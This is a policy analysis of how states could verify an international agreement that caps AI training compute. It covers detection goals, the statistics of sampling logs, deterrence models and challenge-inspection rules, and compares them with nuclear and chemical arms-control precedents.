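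The three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. A run of $10^{24}$ operations, which a thousand H100s could finish in about a month, falls below that scale.

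Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. One of the more promising methods is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In training, chips must constantly exchange large updates to the model's parameters, whereas a chip that answers users' questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group a very slow link to the outside, so that it can serve users but can't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access and monitoring, but wouldn't need to see the code.

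The Oxford report is the most optimistic of the three. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a project in which they pool resources. They judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock, while separate monitoring devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. The similarity of the three reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote the Oxford report and each also co-wrote one of the other two.

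Work published in 2026 describes some of these devices more concretely but doesn't change the overall picture much. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes of the traffic, short strings that change if anyone alters the data, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors could later demand the original data behind some of the hashes and have a secure facility check it against the declared work. An optical splitter would let the data centre's operator see exactly what the inspectors receive.

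Cankaya and colleagues have designed but not built a demonstration device, which they estimate would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret training run inside the building, but it wouldn't directly stop the run, and it does nothing about undeclared data centres.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists physical inspection and power monitoring as deployable now, but says operation counters on chips, proof of training and hardware off-switches still need research. Another open problem is how to show that a data centre that claims only to answer users isn't secretly training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* expresses confidence in slowing training this way only with at least one demanding safeguard, such as proof of what more than 95% of the computation was for.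 It reports no known prototype that meets that standard.

If A and B signed tomorrow, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, power meters, staff and spies. These methods would be more intrusive than the later technology might be, so A and B may refuse them.

### Three ways a compute limit goes out of date

The best-known problem is better algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, a fixed limit $L$ will after $t$ years permit a model that would first have taken $L \times g^t$ operations. With $L=10^{24}$, $g=3$ and $t=2$, that is

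$$10^{24} \times 3^2 = 9 \times 10^{24}.$$

To keep out the models that it originally kept out, the limit would have to fall to about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$.

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about 4. If the factor is between 1.8 and 5.3, then after two years a model trained within a fixed limit of $10^{24}$ could match one that first took between $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $2.8 \times 10^{25}$. Neither estimate includes models from 2026, when AI systems were doing more of the research,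 so a designer shouldn't treat 5.3 as a ceiling.

Better algorithms also make cheating easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to conceal them, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre of that size would take about 290 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training the same model two years later would take only $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The data centre could finish that in about a month, and one with a tenth of the chips could finish in under eleven months. The MIRI draft's limit is low enough that a thousand hidden chips could break it even without better algorithms. A strict limit therefore has to depend mostly on tracking chips from the factory, with satellites as a supplement.

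A second weakness is that developers can split a run. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could train one model together over long-distance links, and to be safe, Harack and colleagues assume that this would lose little efficiency. The MIRI draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast links, or work together on a task. Inspectors can see a building and measure a link, but they would need the logs from both ends to establish that distant chips shared a task.

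Firms can also split a training run, with one company training a model up to the limit and selling it to another that continues the training. A cumulative count of operations that carries over with the model would prevent this, provided the second company declares where its model came from. The count would still not cover a firm that trains a new model on text written by a larger model, unless the rule includes the operations that produced the text.

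The limit can also fail after training ends, because a finished model may become more capable if its users give it software tools or let it compute for longer before it answers. The MIRI draft's definition of training leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, so its limit wouldn't cover either of these. The draft also treats further training of any model that predates the treaty as post-training. A state could therefore take an existing model that was trained with far more than $10^{24}$ operations and add up to $10^{23}$ more. To notice such gains, inspectors would have to retest old models as new tools appear, and an agreement that covers only new runs would give them no reason to.

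### Who may change the limit

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the ceilings on training compute in the agreements they compare range from $10^{24}$ FLOP in MIRI's proposal to $10^{27}$ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and one other proposal. Threefold progress a year would cover that thousandfold gap in a little over six years, so someone will have to revise whatever ceiling the negotiators choose.

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can approve new thresholds without a formal amendment, which any state could block and which would usually be too slow. The Director-General can change a threshold immediately for thirty days, but only if inaction would pose a security risk. To keep the change longer, the Council first seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes, with a majority of members present and voting required.

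The emergency power is needed for sudden jumps in efficiency. A yearly vote could keep up with ordinary progress, because at threefold a year, efficiency improves by only about 10% in thirty days. But suppose someone publishes a method that cuts the computation needed for training tenfold. A cluster of 30,000 H100s can perform $10^{24}$ operations in less than a day, so if the Director-General had to wait a month for the Council, a state could finish many runs under the old limit. If the Director-General acts first and the Council disagrees, a developer has lost a month. That is much less harmful, so the draft is right to let the Director-General move first.

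The draft's default is less satisfactory because the old limit returns if the Council can't find a majority within thirty days, even though the new training method is still public. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General may issue the same change again. Negotiators could make it easier to lower a limit than to raise one, for example by keeping an emergency reduction in force until a majority votes to end it. They could also schedule the limit to fall each year unless the Council stops it.

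A schedule can also be wrong. If the limit falls threefold a year while algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.8, after five years the limit will be about 13 times stricter than intended. The draft lets the agency correct this by testing models trained within the limits and using the results to revise the limits. If the agency gave the same tests every year to models trained just below the limit, rising scores would show roughly how fast the limit was losing its effect.

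Lowering the limit also makes inspection more expensive, because it covers smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about a hundred H100s. Most of these may not do AI work, but inspectors would need some basis for excluding those that don't.

Under the US-China agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed, either government could veto a lower limit. The government with the better algorithms would often have reason to use its veto, since a fixed limit lets it train the more capable model. The two governments would therefore do better to agree on a schedule for lowering the limit at the start, before either knows which of them a fixed limit would favour.

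## Setting detection goals and error rates

Once governments A and B have agreed on a limit, they still have to set a detection goal for the inspectors. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) asks, for any compute threshold, how large an undeclared run the inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. Until the two governments answer these questions, there is no standard for judging whether the inspectorate is reliable.

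Reliability has four parts. The missed-violation rate is the share of real breaches that inspectors fail to report, and the detection probability is one minus that rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest sites that they wrongly report. Timeliness is how soon they report a breach after it begins. Repeatability is how often two teams with the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Some of that agreement happens by chance, since two teams that each flag 10% of files at random will agree on about 82% of them.

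If inspectors lower the threshold for raising an alarm, they will miss fewer violations but make more false accusations. For example, if they report every data hall with a few unexplained megawatts, they will accuse many operators who are only running weather forecasts. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once.

### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The IAEA bases its detection goals on what a state would need to make a nuclear bomb. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device cannot be ruled out, and conversion time as the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. Estimates of conversion time are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the state has already built the plants it needs and tested its methods.

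| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantity determines how much inspectors must be able to detect, and the conversion time determines how often they must look. According to an older IAEA glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time, but could be longer where the agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear activity. When inspectors check a sample of items, they commonly aim for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. In statistical tests for missing material, the agency generally sets the false-alarm probability at around 1%.

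An AI inspectorate could copy this method. Its significant quantity would be the smallest training run that could produce a model the parties fear, and the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ operations already serves this purpose. That number has a weaker basis than the 8 kg of plutonium, because the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, while weapons physics stays the same. The length of the training run would correspond to conversion time.

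### How long a covert run takes

Assume that a state uses H100s, each with a peak of 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s), and gets 40% of that in practice. With $n$ chips, a run of $10^{24}$ operations takes

$$\frac{10^{24}}{n \times 990 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4}\ \text{seconds}.$$

| H100s | Time for $10^{24}$ operations | Time for $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
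| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures assume that everything else is ready. They also assume that large clusters are as efficient as small ones and that nothing breaks.

Under the stricter limit, inspectors have about as much time with a hidden hall of 1,000 chips as with plutonium in used fuel. With a hall of 10,000 chips, they have less time than with plutonium metal. Satellites would usually spot a hall of 10,000 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals them. Declared sites can compute even faster. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one Google data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, which could perform $10^{24}$ operations in three and a half hours.

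Occasional visits are likely to miss short training runs. If inspectors arrive at random moments, once a month on average, they have a 62% chance of arriving during a 29-day run but only a 9% chance for a three-day one. They may still find evidence afterwards, since logs outlast the run. But Daley points out that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors can seal recovered plutonium, but they can't be sure they have found every copy of a file.

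The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that the IAEA in practice gave its quantity goal more weight than its timeliness goal when it evaluated its own work (FDD 2017). An AI inspectorate with a strict limit should probably give timeliness more weight. It would need instruments that run continuously at large declared sites and raise an alarm within hours, and it would have to find the chips at hidden sites before the run started.

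The deadline could be later than the end of the run if a finished model takes months to turn into a military or economic advantage, because A could still respond to a discovery made after the run. Much depends on how many months A would have, and that number is a guess.

### Checking a sample of the logs

Inspectors won't have time to recheck everything a data centre did. Suppose B's hall, which performed about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 180 days, keeps 1,000 logs that each cover an equal share of the work, or $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. B has falsified 20 of them to hide a run of $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. The inspectors pick 100 logs at random and, we assume, recognize a false one whenever they see it. The probability that all 100 are genuine is

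$$\frac{\binom{980}{100}}{\binom{1000}{100}} \approx 0.12,$$

so they find at least one false log with a probability of about 0.88. Checking a tenth of the logs works this well because one false log out of the 20 is enough.

The IAEA uses an approximate formula to plan in the other direction, from the detection probability it wants to the sample it needs. If $N$ is the number of items, $D$ the number that a cheater would have to falsify, and $\beta$ the acceptable probability of missing them all, the sample size is

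$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

rounded up. With 20 false logs among 1,000, the agency's three usual levels of 20%, 50% and 90% require samples of 12, 35 and 109. If B only wants to hide $10^{24}$ operations, it has to falsify just nine logs, and a 90% chance of detection takes 226 checks. If B could fit the whole run into a single log, it would take 900. The agreement should therefore cap how much work one log may cover, or B will write a few very long ones.

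B must also hand over all 1,000 logs, or fingerprints of them, before it learns which ones the inspectors will pick. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA definition in which a diversion is one step in a plan designed to succeed before anyone discovers it, so inspectors should expect a careful opponent.

If inspectors recognize a false log only 70% of the time, the 0.88 chance of detection falls to about 0.77. False alarms also become more likely with each check. If the false-alarm rate is 1% for each log separately, an honest data centre has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks. To keep the rate for the whole inspection at 5%, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 2,000 times. Inspectors would do better to treat a mismatch as a reason to check further, as the IAEA does when it draws a follow-up sample, and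 to report a violation only if the mismatch remains after that.

### How much to believe an alarm

Now assume that inspectors examine 1,000 sites, that 5% of them hide a violation, and that a whole inspection has a detection probability of 0.88 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The inspectors will catch 44 of the 50 violators. They will also accuse about 48 of the 950 honest sites. The probability that an alarm is true is thus

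$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.88}{0.05 \times 0.88 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.48.$$

So the alarm makes B almost ten times as likely to be guilty as before, but B is still slightly more likely to be innocent. With these numbers, a clean report is more conclusive, since it cuts the probability of a violation from 5% to 0.7%.

Better detection would hardly make alarms more reliable. Even if the inspectors caught every violator, only 51% of alarms would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 82%. This is a good reason for an inspectorate to spend money on rechecking suspicious cases as well as on finding more of them.

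The 5% starting figure, or prior, is invented, and no one has data on how often states cheat on an agreement that doesn't exist. States would also have different priors. If A thought there was a 30% chance that B was cheating, the same alarm would raise A's estimate to 88%, while a neutral state that started at 5% would reach only about 48%, and both would be reasoning correctly. The inspectorate could avoid taking sides by reporting only the strength of the evidence. An alarm is 17.6 times as likely from a violator as from an honest site (0.88 divided by 0.05), and each government could apply that ratio to its own prior.

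A second alarm from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the probability of a violation from 48% to about 94%. If the inspectorate reports only when both tests give an alarm, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%, but it would catch 77% of violators instead of 88%. That is probably worthwhile for a public accusation. For a private request to look inside the hall, one alarm should be enough.

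### Tests that fail together

The 94% depends on the second test making its mistakes independently of the first. Suppose instead that some compliant sites have an unusual feature that triggers false alarms in both tests, so that the second test also flags half of the compliant sites flagged by the first. The probability of a violation after two alarms is then 62%. Both tests can also miss the same violations. If each test misses 12% of violations, about 1.4% escape both when the misses are independent, but the full 12% do when both tests always miss the same ones.

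Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of independent methods to detect more hidden data centres, but their analysis shows that independence is hard to achieve. Satellite images reveal a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Aircraft provide a closer view of the same equipment, so a site with only ordinary air conditioning can escape both. Electricity records can reveal a different sign, the high, steady load that data centres draw day and night, but cryptocurrency mines draw a similar load. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. An honest mine could look suspicious both in its electricity records and, if it needs heavy cooling, from the air.

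Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". That is plausible for a network tap and a whistleblower, for example, but less plausible for network taps and power sensors. Inspectors can attach these devices only to chips they know about, so neither would detect anything in a hidden hall. Whistleblowing and staff interviews could also fail together if B gave the secret work to a few loyal people.

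Repeating one test doesn't solve this. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which average out over many measurements, from systematic errors, which stay the same each time. The inspectors who estimated $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations for B's hall assumed that its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. At 30%, the total would be about $9 \times 10^{25}$, just under the example's threshold of $10^{26}$. Ten teams could repeat the calculation with the same wrong assumption and all report a violation that didn't happen.

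### How much detection deters

An inspectorate doesn't have to catch every cheater if the risk of getting caught keeps most states honest. Let $G$ be what B gains from cheating undetected, compared with complying, and $L$ what it loses if inspectors catch it. If they do so with probability $d$, cheating brings B an average of $(1-d)G - dL$. B does better to comply when

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies an equivalent condition to a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If a country is caught cheating in time, its rival restarts development and both return to the open race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so it is deterred when the probability of timely detection is above $0.7/2.2$,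 or about 32%.

That number is encouragingly low, but it is enough only if the cheater reasons as Gan assumes. A country that cheats anyway, because its leaders are reckless or value winning more than Gan supposes, succeeds 68% of the time. To hold that success rate to 5%, the parties need almost eight times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, this would cost each of them more than four times what it gains from cooperating, so both would refuse.

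Deterrence requires a much higher detection probability if the gain from cheating is decisive. With the penalty still at 1.5, a gain ten times larger requires a detection probability of 82%, and one a hundred times larger requires 98%. Those levels are hard to reach by sampling and harder still by searching for hidden halls. The penalty may also shrink, since a country with a decisive lead might be able to prevent anyone from imposing it. Gan finds that if two countries are level and any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters cheating. An agreement between A and B thus depends partly on whether the two governments believe that a few months' lead would settle the contest, which inspectors can't affect.

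Detection also has to come in time for the rival to respond. In Gan's model, the follower country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to overtake if it cheats when the pause begins. He assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so a follower that waits two years before cheating needs less than six months to overtake. By then, deterring it requires twice as much monitoring. From about month 19, deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. This suggests that a pause on training should also slow the accumulation of chips.

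Gan's inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they wrongly accuse an honest country with probability $f$, and it suffers the same penalty, the condition becomes

$$d > \frac{G+fL}{G+L}.$$

False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter violations, because a country that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. Under one set of assumed payoffs, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required probability from 32% to 35%, and a rate of 30% raises it to 52%.

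Gan says the payoffs are illustrative. Even after decades of inspections, the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and holds only that more detection should deter more. The formula is therefore a poor way to calculate how many inspectors to hire, but it is more useful for working out what someone must believe about gains and penalties to consider a given detection rate adequate.

### Three inspections or seven

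The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviets three. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviets were offering two or three.

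Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 events a year are ambiguous, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose among the 50 at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. If a 40% risk of detection were enough to deter Moscow from testing, seven inspections would be enough but three would not. If a 20% risk were enough, three would do, and if it took 70%, even seven would be too few. The risk needed depended on what secret tests were worth to Moscow, so choosing between the two offers required a judgment about that value, and seismologists had no special knowledge of it.

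Neither government calculated its number this way. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. According to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov rejected the idea that science determined the number. He was defending a low figure, but he was largely right about this.

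In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, observed that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in two remote areas, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, most of which had little military importance. He suggested that the United States could accept Khrushchev's offer of three inspections for the whole country and add two that it could use only in the Kuriles. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. He also suggested five-year quotas with annual ceilings, which would allow up to seven inspections in a single year.

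A and B could borrow the idea. B might accept frequent checks at commercial data centres and a small quota of checks at sites that do military work. But the substitution would be less effective than Wiesner's, because B can choose where to put a secret training run, while the Soviet Union couldn't choose where its earthquakes happened. If B knows that inspectors rarely visit military sites, it will put the secret run at one of them.

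The compromise failed. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections on 15 July 1963, and the American and British negotiators said they would accept a ban in three environments with no inspections. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, the kind Washington had wanted inspectors for.

The number of inspections wasn't the only obstacle, and Moscow may not have wanted a full ban. But opponents of an agreement can always find some violation that inspectors might miss. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody had settled the geology and engineering questions that determined how practical it was. Daley expects opponents of compute thresholds to present every conceivable way of evading them as proof that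 they are worthless. Critics of AI agreements will often be right about a particular loophole, but to decide whether it matters, A and B need to have agreed beforehand on how much they are willing to miss.

Joint trials could at least replace some of the invented error rates with measured ones. Daley recommends tests with agreed assumptions about the cheater, disclosed funding and independent replication. For example, A and B could each hide mock training runs and count how many the inspectors find. They would need many runs, because finding all of 20 would show with 95% confidence only that inspectors miss fewer than about 14%. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, inspectors would have to check about 300 honest sites without a false alarm.

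## Giving inspectors access while protecting secrets

Joint trials could show A and B how often inspectors find a hidden training run, but B will also want to know what else the inspectors would find. Its undeclared hall may train a commercial model on weekdays and sort intercepted messages for B's spies at weekends. Logs that prove the hall trained a commercial model would also reveal the intelligence work. B may therefore refuse an inspection even if it has kept the agreement. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting arms.

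### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, A watches B, and B may arm in secret. In each period B can spend $k$ on a secret programme that succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it hasn't yet succeeded, A detects it with probability $\tau$, which is low when A has only satellites and spies and higher when B lets inspectors in. A rewards B's restraint with concessions in their other disputes, and withdraws them on learning that B has cheated. Let $S$ be the largest reward that A can afford and $G$ what success would be worth to B, compared with being caught. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, A can keep B honest if

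$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \lambda G-k.$$

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, because A learns of the programme either by detecting it or by seeing it succeed. With the invented values $S=10$, $\lambda=0.2$, $G=30$ and $k=1$, A needs a detection probability of at least 37.5%. If success is worth 50 to B instead of 30, A needs at least 87.5%.

This sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, because what the inspectors learn about B's bases and weak points would help A in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, A would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so B won't allow that much. Suppose the most access B can safely allow gives a 60% chance of detection. Then an agreement is possible when success is worth 30, but when it is worth 50 no amount of access satisfies both sides.

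Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In Gan's model, however, sometimes no finite level of monitoring can deter cheating. The results differ mainly because Coe and Vaynman assume monitoring costs nothing and can become perfect. Nobody can yet search a large country for hidden chips that well, so an AI agreement would face Gan's problem as well as the risk that inspections expose secrets.

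The historical evidence comes from Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in shipyards. Talks on land and air forces failed. France insisted on inspectors because factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers, but Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how poorly armed it was, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved enough to count missile silos.

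The British evidence is fairly strong because much of it comes from private cabinet papers, where ministers had less reason to invent excuses. Coe and Vaynman point out that their three cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, but not how much of the spending was caused by the conflict between inspection and secrecy, since some of the governments may simply have preferred to arm.

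### Where AI data centres fall

Inspection conflicts with secrecy more for some technologies than for others. Daley applies work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, to AI. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and industries use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they will see more that is unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

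| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | What states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Easily | A few tasks | Limits checked by satellite |
| Nuclear fuel plants | With difficulty | A few tasks | Intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Easily | Shipbuilding serves many purposes | Limits without inspections |
| Biotechnology | With difficulty | Throughout medicine and industry | A weapons ban without an inspectorate |

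Daley places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. This is reasonable for the buildings, which are large, but the computing inside them is closer to biotechnology because a visitor can't tell by looking whether it is military or civilian. Satellites can therefore help a country find a rival's data center, but they can do almost nothing to show that the computing inside is civilian.

States could reduce the problem by keeping different kinds of computing in separate places. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* asks them to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would expose fewer secrets to inspectors. B could go further and keep its intelligence work out of commercial data centres. This would cost money and show A which buildings matter most to B's spies, but inspectors could then visit most of B's chips without going near those buildings.

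### Who can send inspectors in

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The designer must decide who can start one, who can stop it, and how long the accused state may keep the inspectors waiting.

| Agreement | Who starts it | What stops it | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | Three quarters of the council voting against it within 12 hours | About five days |
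| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA | Fewer than five of eight commission members backing access | 24 days |
| MIRI's book draft | A member state or the agency's analysts, by asking the Council | No majority in favour | 24 hours after the agency calls the inspection |

The chemical rule makes inspections hard to stop, since blocking one takes 31 of the council's 41 votes. Suppose country A asks to inspect country B, and a 15-member AI council has four allies of A, four allies of B and seven members who abstain. Under the chemical rule the inspection would go ahead, because B's allies have only four of the 12 votes needed to block it. Under the MIRI draft it would not, because A's allies lack the majority needed to approve it. Abstaining therefore in effect helps A under the chemical rule and B under the MIRI draft.

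The obvious way to abuse the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections is to invent a suspicion in order to see another state's military site. The convention allows its Executive Council to consider making an abusive accuser pay for the inspection, but the council has only 12 hours to assemble the 31 votes needed to block one.

Nobody has had the chance to abuse the procedure, because no government has publicly invoked it since the convention took effect in 1997, although several have accused others of violations. When Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, it asked the chemical weapons inspectorate to identify the poison in Britain, but not to search a Russian laboratory.

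An accuser has several reasons to hold back. Inspectors may arrive too late and find nothing, which would look like an acquittal. The accused may retaliate with a challenge of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the suspected violation. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cites work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that states hesitate to disclose violations when doing so would expose their intelligence methods.

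In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) say that states don't use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They draw on a database of 33 arms control treaties but give no figures for this claim. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another.

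An automatic alarm would remove the need for someone willing to make an accusation, but false alarms would send inspectors to compliant sites, and a state that knew the trigger level could stay just below it. The alarm is therefore better used to start a limited, confidential check, with inspectors entering the building only if that check fails.

The Iran deal gave the accused much more time. If the IAEA asked to visit a suspected site, Iran had 14 days to settle the agency's concerns. If it didn't, the deal's eight-member commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. A voting rule that depends on a particular coalition can fail when one member leaves. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the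 other four were one vote short.

Delay was the easiest thing to abuse here, though it mattered less for uranium inspections because uranium traces are very hard to clean up. Erased computer records leave no such traces. A hidden hall of 10,000 H100s needs about three days for a run of $10^{24}$ operations, so it could finish eight such runs during a 24-day delay, one during a five-day delay, and only a third of one in 24 hours.

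The MIRI draft rightly sets the shortest wait. It also lets officials watch the site during the wait and search people and vehicles as they leave. This could stop B from driving away with thousands of chips. It probably wouldn't stop B from smuggling out the model itself, since a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

B could also obstruct an inspection by rejecting one proposed inspector after another until the day was over, because both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The draft requires the agency to maintain lists of approved inspectors, but this helps only if B can't remove people from them once an inspection has begun. The draft also doesn't specify who approves the team in the accuser's place when the agency's own analysts raised the suspicion.

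The limit of 20 challenge inspections per state per year protects B from harassment, but B could exploit it by building decoys. If B hides its chips in one of 100 equally suspicious buildings, 20 inspections have a one in five chance of finding them. The Council can raise the limit by majority vote, and should when a state has unusually many suspicious buildings.

### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

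Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state can limit what inspectors see on site through "managed access". It may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned or controlled substances are present. It may also restrict inspectors to some of the rooms, which they pick at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

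Letting inspectors enter only a random sample of rooms protects many secrets and moderately lowers the chance of detection. If B has hidden evidence in five of 100 rooms and inspectors enter 20 at random, they have a 68% chance of entering at least one of those five. As with a sample of logs, this works only if B can't predict which rooms will be chosen or move the evidence afterwards.

Covering equipment works less well for AI than for chemicals. Sarin is illegal in any room, so inspectors can test for it and ignore everything else there. An AI agreement would limit the amount of computing, and inspectors can't add up work they aren't allowed to see. Under a limit of $10^{26}$ operations, B could keep up to about 83% of the hall's $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations secret without the secret part being large enough to hide a violation. Under a limit of $10^{24}$, it could keep less than 1% secret,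 and would have to reveal even its military work unless a machine can check that work without showing it to the inspectors.

Negotiators solved a similar problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants on those terms. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the problem was harder because the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage.

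The two sides settled on limited inspections. American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. According to Coe and Vaynman, a sensor at the Soviet factory showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Americans knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

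Researchers have since designed stricter versions for nuclear warheads. With an information barrier, a sealed device takes a detailed measurement but shows inspectors only a green or red light. Another method, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that two warheads match without revealing what either looks like. In one design, the inspected state preloads sets of neutron detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead produces, like a photographic negative. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same count, so inspectors see a pattern only if the warhead is fake. The inspectors choose at random which set to use on a warhead they already trust and which to use on the one they are checking. A state that prepares one set to match a fake therefore gets caught half the time, and would go undetected through ten rounds only about once in 1,000 attempts.

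For B's hall, a sealed computer could read all the logs, repeat samples of the work and report only whether any run exceeded the limit. A would worry that B had rigged the computer to report no violations, and B would worry that A had hidden a transmitter in it. To guard against both, they could build several identical computers together, each take apart some picked at random, and then use one of the rest. B needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which is proof that a tool collects only what the parties agreed. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that A may have to reveal how its tool works to provide that proof, so A has secrets to protect too.

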